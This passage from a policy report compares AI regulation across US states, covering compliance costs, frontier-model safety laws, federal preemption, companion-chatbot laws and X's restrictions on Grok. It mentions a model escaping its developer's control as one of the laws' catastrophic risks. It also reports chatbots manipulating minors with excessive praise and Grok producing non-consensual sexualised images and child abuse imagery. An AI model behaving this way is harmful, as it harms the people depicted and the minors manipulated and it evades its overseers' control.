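- 40 to 60 hours per system each year on updates

They produced three to five sets of documents per system, and 60 to 70% of the content overlapped.

The overlap is close to r, the reusable share of work in the cost formula. The hours assume an average of four jurisdictions, so each assessment took 48 to 64 hours. If an organisation could reuse 65% of the work for each assessment after the first, all four would take 2.05 times as long as one, or roughly 98 to 131 hours. That is about half the time they would take without reuse. The work may overlap less than the text does, however, because someone still has to check each document against each law.

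The data are hard to trust. Etemad works for the company that developed SCITUS, a framework for combining these assessments, and so has an interest in showing that separate ones are wasteful. The paper describes its methods as an analysis of legal texts and a review by experts, with no mention of a survey, and doesn't explain how Etemad chose the organisations or recorded their hours. According to its limitations section, the framework lacks empirical validation, and the case studies in which it saves time are hypothetical.

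The sample is also poorly suited to the question. By Etemad's own account, the federal directive binds federal institutions and Ontario's law binds that province's public sector, so a federal department would not normally have to complete Ontario's assessment as well. As of July 2026, Ontario's AI provisions still lacked the regulations needed to apply them. Only the five private companies in the sample clearly resemble vendors that sell across provinces.

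Etemad also claims that organisations with ten or more systems face costs above $500,000 a year. Assessing ten systems at $45,000 to $75,000 each would cost $450,000 to $750,000, but the annual upkeep is much smaller. The claim holds only if an organisation hires outside experts to reassess every system every year.

The analysis of the laws themselves is easier to check. Etemad extracted 127 requirements from five Canadian jurisdictions and found only two potential conflicts, both of which an organisation could resolve by meeting the stricter or additional requirement. If that is right, Canadian fragmentation consists mostly of repetition, which a vendor can reduce by organising its work better, rather than contradictions, which are harder to avoid.

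### Overlapping federal regulators

The best evidence that fragmentation itself harms small firms comes from outside AI. Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied overlapping federal agencies and linked fragmentation to more exits by small firms. In a summary of the study, they give one example, climate disclosure, which both the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Environmental Protection Agency regulate. They found contradictions more harmful than repetition, so two AI laws with incompatible definitions would probably hurt a start-up more than five nearly identical ones.

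A company can stop selling in Colorado, which limits the harm from divergent state laws, but it can't escape a federal agency's rules and stay in the United States. Conflicts between state laws are harder to resolve, though, because state legislatures have only Congress above them all, while federal agencies answer to one president and one Congress and sometimes write rules jointly.

Fragmentation may also make it harder to sell a company. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets* describes a later study in which firms with more fragmented regulation had more volatile profits, and analysts disagreed more about their future earnings. Buyers find such companies hard to value and are more likely to walk away. Fich and colleagues had found that small firms become more likely to sell as the total amount of regulation grows. Both findings can be true because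 one concerns the amount of regulation and the other the number of agencies that share it. Many start-ups repay their investors by being bought, so a patchwork that deterred buyers could reduce investment even if it caused no start-up to close. But the fragmentation study relies on share prices and analysts' forecasts, which start-ups don't have.

### The reply from defenders of state laws

Defenders of state AI laws think Colorado gave up too much. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington, objects that SB 189 exempts many of the industries most likely to automate important decisions and that people can't sue companies that violate their rights. In October 2026, EPIC and two consumer and children's groups asked Colorado for stronger rules under the new law. The estimates of compliance costs omit the losses of people whom software wrongly rejects for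 a job or a flat. Weaker rules can leave more of these losses with the people affected, even as vendors save money.

The origins of the 2024 law also weaken the argument that state legislation must produce a patchwork. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that its sponsors closely followed a Connecticut bill, and Perault and Ramaswamy describe it as part of a multi-state effort. If several states had enacted the same text, a vendor could have reused most of its paperwork. After Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill and Colorado backed away from its own law, legislatures turned to narrower laws on particular uses. Connecticut passed a law on powerful models and chatbots instead. New York's Senate still approved a Colorado-style bill in 2026 that added independent audits. The campaign against broad laws probably lowered the cost of complying with any one of them, but it may also have left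 small vendors with more laws that differ from one another.

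## Frontier model laws in California, New York and Illinois

After California passed its law on frontier models, the industry's name for the most powerful AI models, New York and Illinois passed laws that repeat most of its text. No other state enacted a copy of Colorado's 2024 law.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the state's frontier model law, SB 53, in September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill that would also have put duties on companies that run computing clusters. In its analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that SB 53 took "a very light-touch approach". Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois in July 2026 with SB 315.

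### The three laws side by side

The table is based on the texts in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's database of AI laws, the amending bill published by the New York State Senate (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Training took more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
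| Who has the full duties | Developers with over $500 million in revenue the year before | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None, but developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Same as California | Every year from January 2028 |
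| Registration and fees | None | Every two years, plus a share of the state's costs | Every year, plus a share of the state's costs |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Law takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

Only the Californian law is in force in early December 2026, so nobody can yet observe how companies comply with the other two.

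Published summaries of these laws sometimes contain mistakes. CSIS gives Illinois's usual reporting deadline as 15 days, but the enrolled text sets 72 hours. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, presents Illinois's required monthly updates for anonymous whistleblowers as an improvement on California's law, but California requires them too.

All three laws concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. The laws list the same ten topics in the same order, and a developer's framework has to explain how it handles each one. The topics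 include testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting unreleased models from theft and managing the risks of using its own models internally.

The three laws differ slightly in wording. New York requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require a description of how it "approaches" them. A company that writes its framework to New York's wording should satisfy all three laws.

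### Below the revenue threshold

A company that trains a frontier model but earns $500 million or less has much lighter duties. Before a release, it must publish a short report including the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It also has to report critical incidents, and it can't make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The million-dollar penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers.

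Revenue includes that of affiliates (companies under common control), so a small laboratory becomes subject to the full duties if a large company acquires it. A laboratory with billions in investment but few paying customers is not subject to them.

In California and New York, a small vendor that fine-tunes someone else's model is regulated only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. This is true even though the threshold counts the original training run together with later modifications, which could make the vendor's version of a frontier model seem to be a frontier model itself. Illinois shortened the definition of a regulated company and left out the words about the company's own use, so lawyers could argue that it covers these vendors. Even on the broadest reading, a start-up with modest revenue would have to produce only the short report and any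 incident reports.

### How the texts came to match

The New York legislature passed a rather different RAISE Act in June 2025. CSIS describes an earlier version that covered models costing over $100 million in compute, as well as distilled models (smaller ones trained to imitate a larger one) costing at least $5 million. A developer would have had to check each model against two definitions, one for each state.

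Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the act on condition that the legislature amend it, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. The amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it with text modelled on California's law. The state Senate approved the replacement 58 to 1, and Hochul signed it in March 2026, according to PRIA's *New York S 8828*.

The amendment raised the share of compliance work that a company can reuse, which is r in the cost formula. If a developer can reuse 95% of its work, complying in three states costs 1 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.1 times as much as complying in one, compared with three times as much if it can reuse nothing.

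The laws are also similar partly because the same few companies lobbied in every capital. CSIS attributes the similarity more to governments, companies and experts influencing one another than to the EU exporting its AI Act. It also finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while those that mirrored what companies already did became law. According to the opening findings of both the California and New York statutes, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily.

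The three laws could still diverge. New York's new oversight office may consider additional reporting requirements. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update that state's thresholds. It must consider federal and international thresholds, but the law doesn't mention those of other states. CSIS describes a pending Michigan bill that would apply to developers that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one model and more than $100 million on models over 12 months. That test could cover companies that the three existing laws mostly exempt.

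### Letting a federal standard stand in

Each law also has an interoperability clause, under which a company can follow a federal standard instead of the state's. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains the procedure:

1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's requirements.
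2. The developer declares to the agency that it will follow the federal document.
3. Following that document then counts as complying with the state's requirements, and breaking it counts as violating state law.

Since a guidance document is enough, the clauses could work without an act of Congress. In California and New York, they cover only the reporting of critical incidents, and New York still requires copies of the reports. Illinois allows a federal standard to replace more of its law, including the framework and the audits, but only if it requires equivalent audits.

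The clauses don't apply between states, so a developer that reports an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services still has to report it to New York's financial regulator and to Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general. But sending the same report to all three states takes little extra work.

Morrison Foerster thinks the clauses may also protect the state laws in court. A judge can find that a state law conflicts with federal law even when Congress hasn't expressly overridden it. Such a conflict is harder to argue when the state law accepts compliance with the federal one.

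### OpenAI's and Anthropic's strategies

OpenAI wants other large states to copy the three laws. Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, calls this "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. If enough states pass laws that mirror one another, they create a national standard in practice before Congress enacts one. Lehane wants states to adopt a public safety framework with risk assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits, and to leave highly technical reviews and national security to the federal government.

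Anthropic has supported state laws as they have become stricter. In 2025 it published a proposal for transparency rules for state, federal or international use, and then endorsed SB 53. The proposal was fairly light, and CSIS notes that it was the only one of nine frameworks to omit security measures such as protecting a model's weights.

Neither strategy affects most start-ups as long as the thresholds don't change. The companies most affected are those just below $500 million in revenue. If the framework, filings and audit cost any large developer $5 million a year (an invented figure), that is 1% of revenue for a company that has just crossed the threshold and 0.025% for one with $20 billion. If later laws double the cost, the shares become 2% and 0.05%.

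Laws that keep getting stricter would therefore widen the gap between new and established large developers. If more states copied the same law, the gap would widen much less, since each extra state adds little work. But a cost of 2% of revenue probably wouldn't determine whether a company of that size survives, because training a frontier model costs far more.

Reverse federalism could still favour established developers in another way, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already done much of the work by writing their frameworks voluntarily. Vogel's German carmakers were in a similar position when they backed strict limits. But if other states copy the three laws closely, they will also copy the thresholds, which would protect small developers from bills like Michigan's.

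### How many developers the thresholds catch

In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. CSIS, which reports the figure, counts about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, all of which would exceed the EU AI Act's lower threshold for systemic risk. The actual number above 10²⁶ is probably higher, since developers often don't publish how much compute they used.

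Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites forecasts of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those forecasts are right and the threshold doesn't move, the compute test will exempt fewer companies over time. The revenue test would then be the main protection for small developers. In SB 53, California's legislature found that smaller companies' models may one day need additional legislation.

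### Costs for companies the laws don't cover

Companies that build on a frontier model could be affected indirectly, through higher prices or extra paperwork. *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, written for clients by the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, says that most businesses fall outside the law but "may feel the effects through vendor diligence", the checks that companies run on their suppliers. Lehane also warns that a patchwork of laws would divert resources at start-ups. Both are predictions, and neither source gives figures.

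The effect on prices should be tiny. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends $20 million a year on compliance, again an invented figure, and passes all of it on to customers. Its prices would rise by 0.1%, so a start-up that pays $1 million a year for access to the model would pay another $1,000.

Paperwork could matter more, because a hospital that buys a start-up's product might ask how the underlying model was tested, and answering takes staff time. But the model supplier's framework and risk summaries are public, so the start-up can pass them on, and the laws might even save it work.

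Illinois may also face a shortage of auditors. The state bars an audit firm from having a financial interest in the developer and requires it to have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Few firms probably have much of that experience yet. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date leaves about a year and a half to build that expertise.

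If auditors are scarce in 2028, new companies will probably suffer most. A developer that crosses the revenue threshold after that date has 90 days to hire an auditor, while its larger competitors will already have theirs.

However, the statute requires only an audit of whether the developer complied with the law and an assessment of its internal controls. This is less than third-party evaluation of models, which is how CSIS classes the requirement. An accounting firm could do much of the work with a few hired specialists, so the supply of auditors could grow fairly quickly. Demand also looks small at first, at one audit a year for each large developer.

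No evidence on a shortage exists yet, because no developer has had to comply with the audit rule. Nobody has measured how the three laws affect market concentration either.

### One framework and several sets of forms

OpenAI published a single company-wide Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, and wrote it to fit the laws of all three states, according to Crowell & Moring. In December 2025, just before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to cover what the law requires, and kept its older voluntary safety policy as a separate document. Neither company wrote a separate framework for each state.

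Two companies are a small sample, but the others have little reason under these laws to behave differently. As with the EU's code of practice, a company tests the same model that it releases everywhere. People in states without such a law can also read the document on the company's website. Crowell & Moring advises developers to run one programme for all three states, designed around the shortest reporting deadline.

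The GW Regulatory Studies Center also expects developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, much as it says companies did with the GDPR. The GDPR is a poor comparison, since Frankenreiter found that most American services that strengthened their privacy policies gave Europeans more rights than Americans. The prediction may still be right, because a safety test is harder to vary by location than a right to delete data.

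Companies will still have to prepare different paperwork for different states. New York and Illinois have separate registration forms and renewal dates, and each will charge large developers "pro rata" shares of its administrative costs. Neither law defines how to calculate the shares. If a state divided $10 million equally among five developers, each would pay $2 million, which is 0.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.01% for one with $20 billion. If the state divided the costs in proportion to revenue, the smaller company would pay less.

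### Attempts at federal override

Congress has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI, but none of the attempts has become law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill. Republican lawmakers tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

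An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration depends on courts, funding conditions and federal agencies. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement on when federal rules override a state law such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado replaced its law before a court ruled on the merits of the suit against the state.

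The most developed proposal in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their 269-page discussion draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It copied the $500 million threshold and the definition of catastrophic risk, and set penalties of up to $1 million a day. According to an accompanying document from Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws and let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft turned the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

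The two have since introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan's office published a summary that calls instead for "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal one would survive. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the sponsors are rewriting the bill to protect stronger state rules.

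Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). So Anthropic, like OpenAI, ultimately wants a federal law, although it has supported state laws in the meantime.

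A federal ceiling would leave developers with one set of rules on these subjects, at least until it expired. A federal floor would allow any number of stricter state laws, whereas Congress limited the number of standards for cars to two. Under a floor, developers would probably use a single framework that meets the strictest state's law, as they are starting to do now.

Small vendors would gain little from either version. The June draft exempted state laws on the use and deployment of AI, and the FRONTIER Act would leave in place states' protections for minors and their rules for businesses that deploy AI. The draft would have overridden a California law that requires developers, including small ones, to publish summaries of their training data. But a start-up that builds a chatbot on another company's model would still have to follow every state's chatbot law.

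## State laws on companion chatbots

A companion chatbot keeps up a personal relationship with its user over many conversations, as a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. Replika and Character.AI are the best-known services, but small companies sell similar ones, often built on another company's model. Unlike the frontier model laws, the state laws compared below have no size thresholds that exempt start-ups.

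### Twelve states, and second laws in two of them

By September 1, 2026, twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. California and New York each added a second law in the autumn, bringing the twelve states' total to at least fourteen. At least eight states also have laws on chatbots that offer mental health care.

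More chatbot laws may follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists about 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states this year. President Trump's order against state AI laws makes an exception for child safety, so the federal campaign against those laws mostly leaves chatbot laws alone.

The table compares the enacted texts of four of these laws: California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) and Georgia's *Senate Bill 540* (2026).

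| | California (SB 243) | Washington (HB 2225) | Oregon (SB 1546) | Georgia (SB 540) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | July 1, 2027 |
| Notice to adults that the bot is AI | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | At the start, then every three hours | Only if a reasonable person would think it human | At the start, then every three hours |
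| Reminders to minors | Every three hours, with advice to take a break | Every hour | Every three hours, with advice to take a break | Every hour |
| When the rules for minors apply | Operator knows the user's age | Operator knows, or the bot is aimed at minors | Operator knows or has reason to believe | Operator knows or should have known; for most duties, also if the bot is aimed at minors |
| Age check | None | None | None | Before features that may produce sexually explicit content |
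| Enforcement | Users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | State consumer protection law, which also lets users sue | Users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Attorney general, up to $10,000 per knowing violation |

Tennessee's SB 1493 does not fit in the table because the version that passed puts no duties on vendors.

These laws all place the duties on the company that offers the bot to the public, whichever model it runs on (Eichen, *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*). Georgia's law adds that the developer of an AI service is not liable if a separate company offers it to the public. So a three-person start-up running a companion app on a rented model would carry the whole burden of the Georgia law.

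State laws on companion chatbots differ more in which chatbots they cover than in what they require. California covers a bot that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which could include a general assistant or a tutor. Oregon and Georgia cover only systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. A general chatbot that never asks such questions could therefore be covered in California but not in Oregon or Georgia. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have the broadest definitions and, in Eichen's account, cover publicly available services that primarily simulate human conversation. A small vendor first has to work out which of these laws apply to it.

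Summaries of these laws can be inaccurate. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists Georgia among the states that require reminders every three hours but omits its hourly rule for minors. Engine calls Oregon's law the first chatbot law to let users sue, but California's already did. Engine's description of Tennessee's law is even less accurate.

### Reminders, and why one hourly notice is tempting

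A reminder that the user is talking to software belongs in the interface. The vendor needs a timer and a line of text, and setting a different interval for one state is a simple configuration change.

To show hourly reminders only to minors in Washington, a vendor has to know which users are minors. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, expects some operators to avoid this by showing the hourly notice to everyone. An operator could meet the reminder rules of all four states by telling users that the bot is an AI and suggesting a break, both at the start and every hour after that. California would still require a separate warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

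Adults would see four notices in a three-hour conversation instead of two, and it isn't obvious that they would gain much from them. The policy writer Dean Ball argued in a January newsletter essay, *The AI Patchwork Emerges*, that there was very little evidence linking teenagers' suicidal behaviour to confusion about whether the chatbot was human.

### Self-harm responses and limits on what the bot may say

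All twelve states require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and the four laws in the table bar companies from offering a companion chatbot without one. The vendor can run a classifier over the user's messages and show a crisis line when it detects a risk, add an output filter, or train the model to respond in a certain way. A start-up that uses another company's model can add the classifier and the output filter itself.

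The requirements differ in their details. Washington and Georgia cover eating disorders, and Georgia also covers threats of violence and requires an escalation procedure. Oregon requires clinical best practices for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, and lets the chatbot refer people under 25 to a youth line instead of the national 988 lifeline. None of these requirements contradicts another, so a vendor can write one protocol that combines them, and it would be hard to justify a weaker one for Texas.

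The reporting duties also overlap. Washington, Oregon and Georgia require chatbot operators to publish the number of crisis referrals they make each year, and California requires operators to report that number to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention starting in July 2027.

The limits on conversations with minors are harder to meet. California's 2025 law restricts only sexual material. Washington lists eight manipulative techniques, including "excessive praise" meant to foster attachment, and Georgia has a similar list. In Oregon, operators must also try to stop the bot from misrepresenting its training data to a minor. A start-up that rents its model from another company may not know what the training data were, but it could tell the bot to decline questions about it.

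A vendor can enforce these limits in the system prompt, in a filter or in post-training, but none of these methods will work every time. Most of the duties require only "reasonable measures", so an occasional failure may not break the law. The natural design is one restricted mode for teenagers, strict enough for every state. As with the reminders, the vendor must first decide which users are teenagers.

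### Age checks

California, Washington and Oregon do not require companies to check users' ages. Georgia requires a check only before a user can access sexually explicit features, and companies can't keep identity documents longer than they need to complete it. Colorado requires operators to make commercially reasonable efforts to estimate age, according to Tobey and colleagues.

New York goes furthest. Its second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, bans twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature for users under 18. Providers must offer several ways to verify age, including at least one that doesn't rely on government ID (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so companies have about nine weeks to prepare. The attorney general can seek damages, the destruction of data and the shutdown of the chatbot (Levy, 2026,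 *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

Vendors that buy age checks from a supplier pay for each user, so the expense is hardest on firms that earn little per user, whatever their size. If a check costs $1 (an invented figure), it takes half a year's revenue from a free app that earns $2 per user a year in advertising, and just over 1% from one that charges $70 a year. By contrast, to estimate age from behaviour, a company must first build the software, which is a fixed cost that a large vendor can spread over hundreds of millions of accounts.

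Checking ages can also add to a company's legal duties. In California, the duties towards a minor begin when the operator knows the user's age, so a company that never asks has fewer. If it checks ages nationwide to satisfy New York, it will also learn which Californian users are minors and owe them the extra protections. A vendor that wants to do the minimum therefore has a reason to check ages only in states that require it, but one that already has a restricted mode for teenagers has little reason to vary its checks by state.

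In its *Veto Request Letter on GA SB 540* (2026), the tech industry trade group CCIA quoted a 2023 industry report that smaller companies "may not be able to sustain their business" if they had to use costly age checks. It also argued that monitoring duties and heavy penalties would push companies to exclude minors altogether. Both are forecasts by opponents of the bill, and one of their premises doesn't hold for the final law. CCIA objected to parental access to all of a child's interactions, but the law requires only tools for managing settings and screen time.

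The worry about penalties is better founded, because Georgia counts each day and each affected user as a separate violation. If a company knowingly failed to show hourly reminders to 50 teenagers for 30 days, the maximum penalty would be 50 × 30 × $10,000, or $15 million. The attorney general can give some first-time offenders 30 days to fix the problem, but not companies that broke the law knowingly.

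Private lawsuits in Oregon and California look less dangerous to vendors than those under Illinois's biometric law, because users must show injury or loss, not just a technical violation. Oregon's law gives the attorney general no power to enforce it, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*, so enforcement there depends on users who sue.

Courts may strike down some of these duties. Ball guesses they will find that most age-verification laws for chatbots violate the First Amendment, because minors also have a right to receive speech.

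### A ban on training, and what Tennessee enacted

In December 2025 a Tennessee senator introduced SB 1493, which would have made it a Class A felony to knowingly train AI to "provide emotional support, including through open-ended conversations with a user" or to act as a companion (PPC Land, *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony*). Class A felonies are Tennessee's most serious crimes short of first-degree murder and carry sentences of 15 to 60 years. The bill would also have let courts order a defendant to stop operating the system or retrain it (Tennessee General Assembly, 2026).

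Tennessee's bill would have punished training a model to comfort people, so a vendor could not have complied by filtering or otherwise changing the model's responses to users there. Blocking the state altogether would not have complied either, though a company with no users in Tennessee might have been an unlikely target, and courts would have to decide whether the state could prosecute someone for training a model in California. The safe options were to train a separate model without the skill or to drop it for everyone. Almost any general chatbot offers some emotional support, so the second option would have let one state decide how chatbots behave in the other 49.

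The bill would have affected companies unevenly. A start-up that makes a companion by adding only a system prompt to a rented model has arguably not trained anything, though its supplier has. A start-up that fine-tunes the model would probably have been subject to the bill.

None of this became law. Both chambers replaced the text on April 23, and the act that took effect on May 22 only orders a study. TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026), from the state commission conducting the study, confirms that the felony was part of the original bill. The report is due January 31, 2027, according to the bill-tracking service FastDemocracy (2026). The only chatbot rule Tennessee passed this year bars a bot from presenting itself as a qualified mental health professional, which a vendor can handle with a prompt and a filter.

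Engine nevertheless lists the felony as enacted, along with $150,000 in damages for private plaintiffs. A founder who relied on that listing could have abandoned a product over a law that doesn't exist. The study might still lead to a new bill in 2027.

Connecticut's law comes closest to regulating the model itself. According to Tobey and colleagues, it forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Other states require reasonable measures against harmful outputs. A good filter may be enough in Connecticut if "the bot" means the whole product. But if it means whatever the model could do when users push it, hardly any model would pass, and vendors would realistically have to turn away minors in the state, which they can do at sign-up without retraining the model.

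California's second law, from September, also applies to the model. According to Levy, developers must assess a model's risks to children, show what they did to eliminate them, and submit to an independent audit. The audit would burden small developers most, unless the law exempts them.

### What the large services changed, and when

The big vendors' main protections for teenagers do not vary by state, and several were in place before the country's first state law on companion chatbots took effect in New York in November 2025.

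In October 2024, the month a Florida mother sued Character.AI over her son's suicide, the company announced a notice after an hour of use and a clearer disclaimer that its characters aren't real people. A year later, citing news reports and questions from regulators, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by November 25, 2025, and introduce age checks. California's governor had signed SB 243 sixteen days earlier, so the law may have played a part. But SB 243 requires neither age checks nor a ban on minors, which suggests that the lawsuits and publicity played a larger one.

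OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025 and parental controls in September, a month after the parents of a California teenager sued it over his death. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and applying more restrictive settings to those it judged to be under 18. This covered consumer accounts generally, but came later in the EU because of regional requirements. Also in January, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters across its apps until it had a new version.

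These policies look like single standards, and mostly voluntary ones in Frankenreiter's terms. Keeping two versions would not have been expensive, and no state yet required most of what the companies did. Lawsuits may plausibly explain why companies chose one policy everywhere. A grieving family can sue under ordinary liability law from any state, so limiting the protection to California would save little and look bad in court. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their general consumer protection laws.

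Replika, which is meant for adults, changed under pressure from Italy's data protection authority. In February 2023 the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, partly because it had no real age check, and later fined its developer €5 million. This enforcement against one company under privacy law had the effect that a chatbot statute might have had.

McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reported for NPR that tech companies were trying to write the safety rules so that some of their key products would be exempt. A definition that covers dedicated companion chatbots but not general assistants would put the compliance work on specialist vendors, many of them small, even though a teenager could have much the same conversation with a general assistant.

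### Small services

There is no well-documented case of a small companion service closing, blocking a state or selling itself because of one of these laws. Any such case would be early, because the laws in nine of the twelve states don't apply until 2027. Small apps also tend to disappear without explaining why.

The known exits have explanations other than state companion laws. The companion app Dot shut down in October 2025, a month before New York's law took effect, and its founders said their visions for it had diverged. The nearest thing to consolidation came in August 2024, when Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, before the first companion law or big lawsuit.

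New rules in Washington, Oregon and New York all take effect on January 1, 2027. Researchers could record which companion apps are available in each state before and after that date, and compare the changes with those in states that have no such law. Apps that disappear would be easy to miss without a list made in December 2026.

### California's ballot measure

Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children and chatbots in 2025. Its supporters then tried to pass similar rules through a ballot initiative, the Kids AI Safety Act. OpenAI proposed a rival measure, then agreed in January 2026 on a joint one with Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group behind the original. In mid-2026 Engine still expected an initiative to qualify for the November ballot. It isn't clear that one reached the voters, and the legislature acted before the election by passing the audit law that Newsom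 signed in September.

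## Grok's image editing and blocking by location

The large chatbot services mostly chose one policy for teenagers everywhere. X, Elon Musk's social network, instead set some limits by location for Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI had built into it. In January 2026, after users had filled the site with sexualised pictures of real people who had not consented, X restricted one of Grok's image features for everybody, and a closely related one only in places where the results were illegal.

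### The flood of images and the first responses

xAI opened Grok's image generation and editing to all users in December 2025. People on X could then ask Grok to alter someone's photograph, and the chatbot would post a version in which the person wore a bikini or less. About half of a sample of 20,000 images that the Grok account made between December 25 and January 1 showed people in minimal attire, mostly women, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). TechSpot cites an estimate of 6,700 such images an hour. At least 23,000 images showed child sexual abuse, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

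X first limited image generation to paying subscribers. Critics called this "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*). The limit stopped free users only when they made requests in public replies. They could still edit pictures on X's desktop site, in X's app and in the separate Grok app.

That weekend Malaysia and Indonesia became the first countries to block Grok, according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026). The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on January 12. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened one into xAI on January 14, and X announced further restrictions a few hours later.

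### What X announced on January 14

Press accounts of the announcement differ on where the ban on editing applies. Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, took it to apply only where such edits were illegal. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the ban as worldwide. The Record described the announcement as confusing.

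X's wording supports the reading that the editing ban applies worldwide. According to DW, X said that the Grok account could no longer edit pictures to show "real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", and that this applied to all users, including paying ones. X also said it would geoblock "the ability of all users to generate images of real people" in similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Only the rule on generating images depended on location. If "generate" had included editing a photograph through the Grok account, the second rule would have been redundant there, because the first already covered such edits everywhere. "Generate" therefore most likely means making a new picture from a description.

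The two rules also applied to different parts of the service.

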